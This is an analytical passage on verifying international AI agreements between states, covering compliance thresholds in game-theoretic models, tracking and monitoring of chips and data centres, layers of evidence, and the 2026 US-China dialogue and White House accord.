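If the only penalty is the end of the agreement, a state will comply as long as the agreement is worth more to it than cheating. Suppose that:

- the agreement is worth b to each state in every period, compared with having no agreement
- cheating brings an extra gain of g in the period when it happens
- the other state detects the cheating with probability q and ends the agreement for good
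- a benefit in the next period counts for d times as much as the same benefit now

A state that loses the agreement gives up b in every later period. Today, that loss is worth bd + bd² + bd³ + …, which adds up to bd / (1 − d). The cheat suffers it with probability q, so compliance holds if

g ≤ bdq / (1 − d)

With d = 0.9, the agreement's future is worth 9b. If the chance of detection is 50%, a state will comply unless cheating gains it more than 4.5b. If the chance is 10%, the limit falls to 0.9b. The same limits apply to a state that plans to cheat in every period until the other state finds out.

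False alarms lower the limits because they can end the agreement even if both states are honest. If an honest state has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm each period, the limit falls from 4.5b to about 2.8b when cheating triggers an alarm half the time, and from 0.9b to 0.3b when cheating triggers one 10% of the time.

The formula assumes that the gain from cheating doesn't last. This may be wrong for AI, since a state that secretly trains a much better model could keep its lead after the agreement collapses. Suppose one act of cheating produces a lead worth h in every period from then on. Its total value is h / (1 − d), so compliance now requires

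h ≤ bdq

| Chance of detection | Largest one-off gain that compliance can withstand | Largest lasting gain per period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9b | 0.9b |
| 50% | 4.5b | 0.45b |
| 10% | 0.9b | 0.09b |

Patience normally supports cooperation because patient states care more about losing the agreement. It barely helps when cheating can produce a lasting lead, because patient states also care more about the lead. If the lead is worth as much per period as the agreement, a state gains by cheating even when detection is certain. The verifier therefore has to catch the cheating before it produces a lead.

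Aarne and Petrie analyse this as a race between two states. They give the agreement a value of 1, and give a value of 0 both to losing the race and to a catastrophe that harms both sides. If winning is worth W, the chance of catastrophe is C, and the first state to cheat wins with probability P, cheating doesn't pay as long as

W × (1 − C) × P < 1

They assume that W, the value of winning, is at most 1.5 and that C, the risk of catastrophe, is at least 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has a better than 74% chance of winning. This result depends heavily on these guesses. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. If there is also no risk of catastrophe, it falls to 50%, and any advantage from moving first would break the agreement.

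Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two kinds of agreement. In one, states only verify each other's activity. In the other, the chips themselves block forbidden work. They conclude that the verification agreement would probably be more stable. If the agreement relied on locked chips, a state that secretly learned to unlock its own could race ahead while its rival's stayed locked. Under a verification agreement, the rival could respond as soon as it detected the cheating, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning closer to 50%.

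The argument relies on quick detection and on the rival keeping enough computing power to catch up. The same freedom to respond also means the agreement could collapse suddenly into a dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie accept that verification alone wouldn't be enough if a short burst of forbidden work could bring a decisive advantage. In April 2025, they thought this implausible because the work might have to be finished within hours. But detection can be slow, particularly if the work takes place somewhere the verifier isn't looking.

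### Computing that nobody declares

Every method so far compares a declared run with evidence about that run, so a state could pass all these checks and still train a forbidden model in another building.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that a verifier has to confirm:

- The declared models and outputs came from the declared runs.
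- The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- The known data centres did no other work.
- No one has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A state that plans to cheat will look for the claim that is hardest to check. Even perfect recomputation would check only the first claim and part of the second, so improving it would not stop a state from cheating at a secret site.

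For known data centres, a verifier can compare the available chip time with the work the operator declared. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If verified jobs account for 225,000 of them, the other 15,000 add up to 1.35 million chip-hours over 90 days, enough to matter if the limit on training is low. The verifier also needs an independent measure of how busy the chips were, such as their power consumption.

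Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would cause false alarms. Software that also uses other signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests where operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

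Limiting the connections between chips might be more reliable. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The chips could still send text to users, but not the large volumes of data that machines must exchange to train a model together. An inspector would only need to check the cables and equipment, not the code.

Hidden sites are the harder problem. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas a state could spread a training run over many small data centres. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that they stay there. They could also estimate a newer chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world, provided nobody has stolen its cryptographic keys.

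Tracking works only if inspectors know how many chips each state had at the start. A state may already own unrecorded chips, or it may claim to have lost a shipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that future chips could require a regularly renewed licence, so that missing chips would stop working. This wouldn't affect existing chips.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

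| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Detailed records of what the chips did | Suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | A check on the data passing between chips | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Power meters and similar sensors | An estimate of total computing | Needs trusted machines to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people who know of a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
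| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other state's consent | Hard for third parties to confirm |

The last three layers need little new technology and can reveal an undeclared site. If each independently had a 30% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 66%. But a state could weaken all three at once by keeping the project small and watching its staff closely. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a smaller operation might escape notice.

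### How feasible is it?

Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could become verifiable within about five years, even under deliberately difficult assumptions. They assumed that states could train models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that the rules might have to cover secret military work. Their plan needs dedicated verification hardware in data centres and another data centre, verified by both states, where sensitive checks can run. They expect that states can already verify agreements to pool resources, but that verification of AI-enabled weapons will remain limited even after five years of effort.

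Ansari is more sceptical. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most, such as counters on chips and cryptographic proof of training, are among the least mature. According to one estimate that Ansari cites, on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Meanwhile, chip production may spread to more countries, which would make new security features harder to impose.

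Even Baker and colleagues, who are broadly optimistic, expect states to be able to get around the chips, taps and sensors until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they surveyed would take years to develop, although physical inspections could start immediately. The two camps differ mainly on whether governments will invest early enough and allow enough access, which better designs on paper cannot settle.

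Ansari also argues that critics shouldn't demand perfectly tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals and other measures that reveal tampering, and AI inspectors could do the same. This standard is reasonable if cheating takes months and leaves time to respond, but much less reassuring if a state can steal a model or gain a decisive lead before anyone examines the seal.

### The 2026 dialogue and accord

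The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed on a way to verify each other's work. After a summit between their presidents, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026 (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange is due by November.

The channel could help one state warn the other about an accident or ask about something suspicious, but it doesn't let the state that asks check whether the answer is true. The dialogue could be used to negotiate what counts as a training run, which records to keep and how to investigate a mismatch. Until the states settle such questions, neither can point to an agreed rule that the other has broken.

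Four days later, the US president and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. With audit dates set in December 2026, there are no results yet to judge it by.

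An auditor with enough access could confirm that a company has safety procedures and follows them. To confirm that a particular training run or evaluation happened as the company reported, the auditor would also need commitments made beforehand and the means to repeat part of the work. The accord is between American companies and their own government, so it gives China no evidence that China could check for itself. Because the accord is not legally enforceable, a company that fails an audit risks its reputation but has no stake to forfeit.
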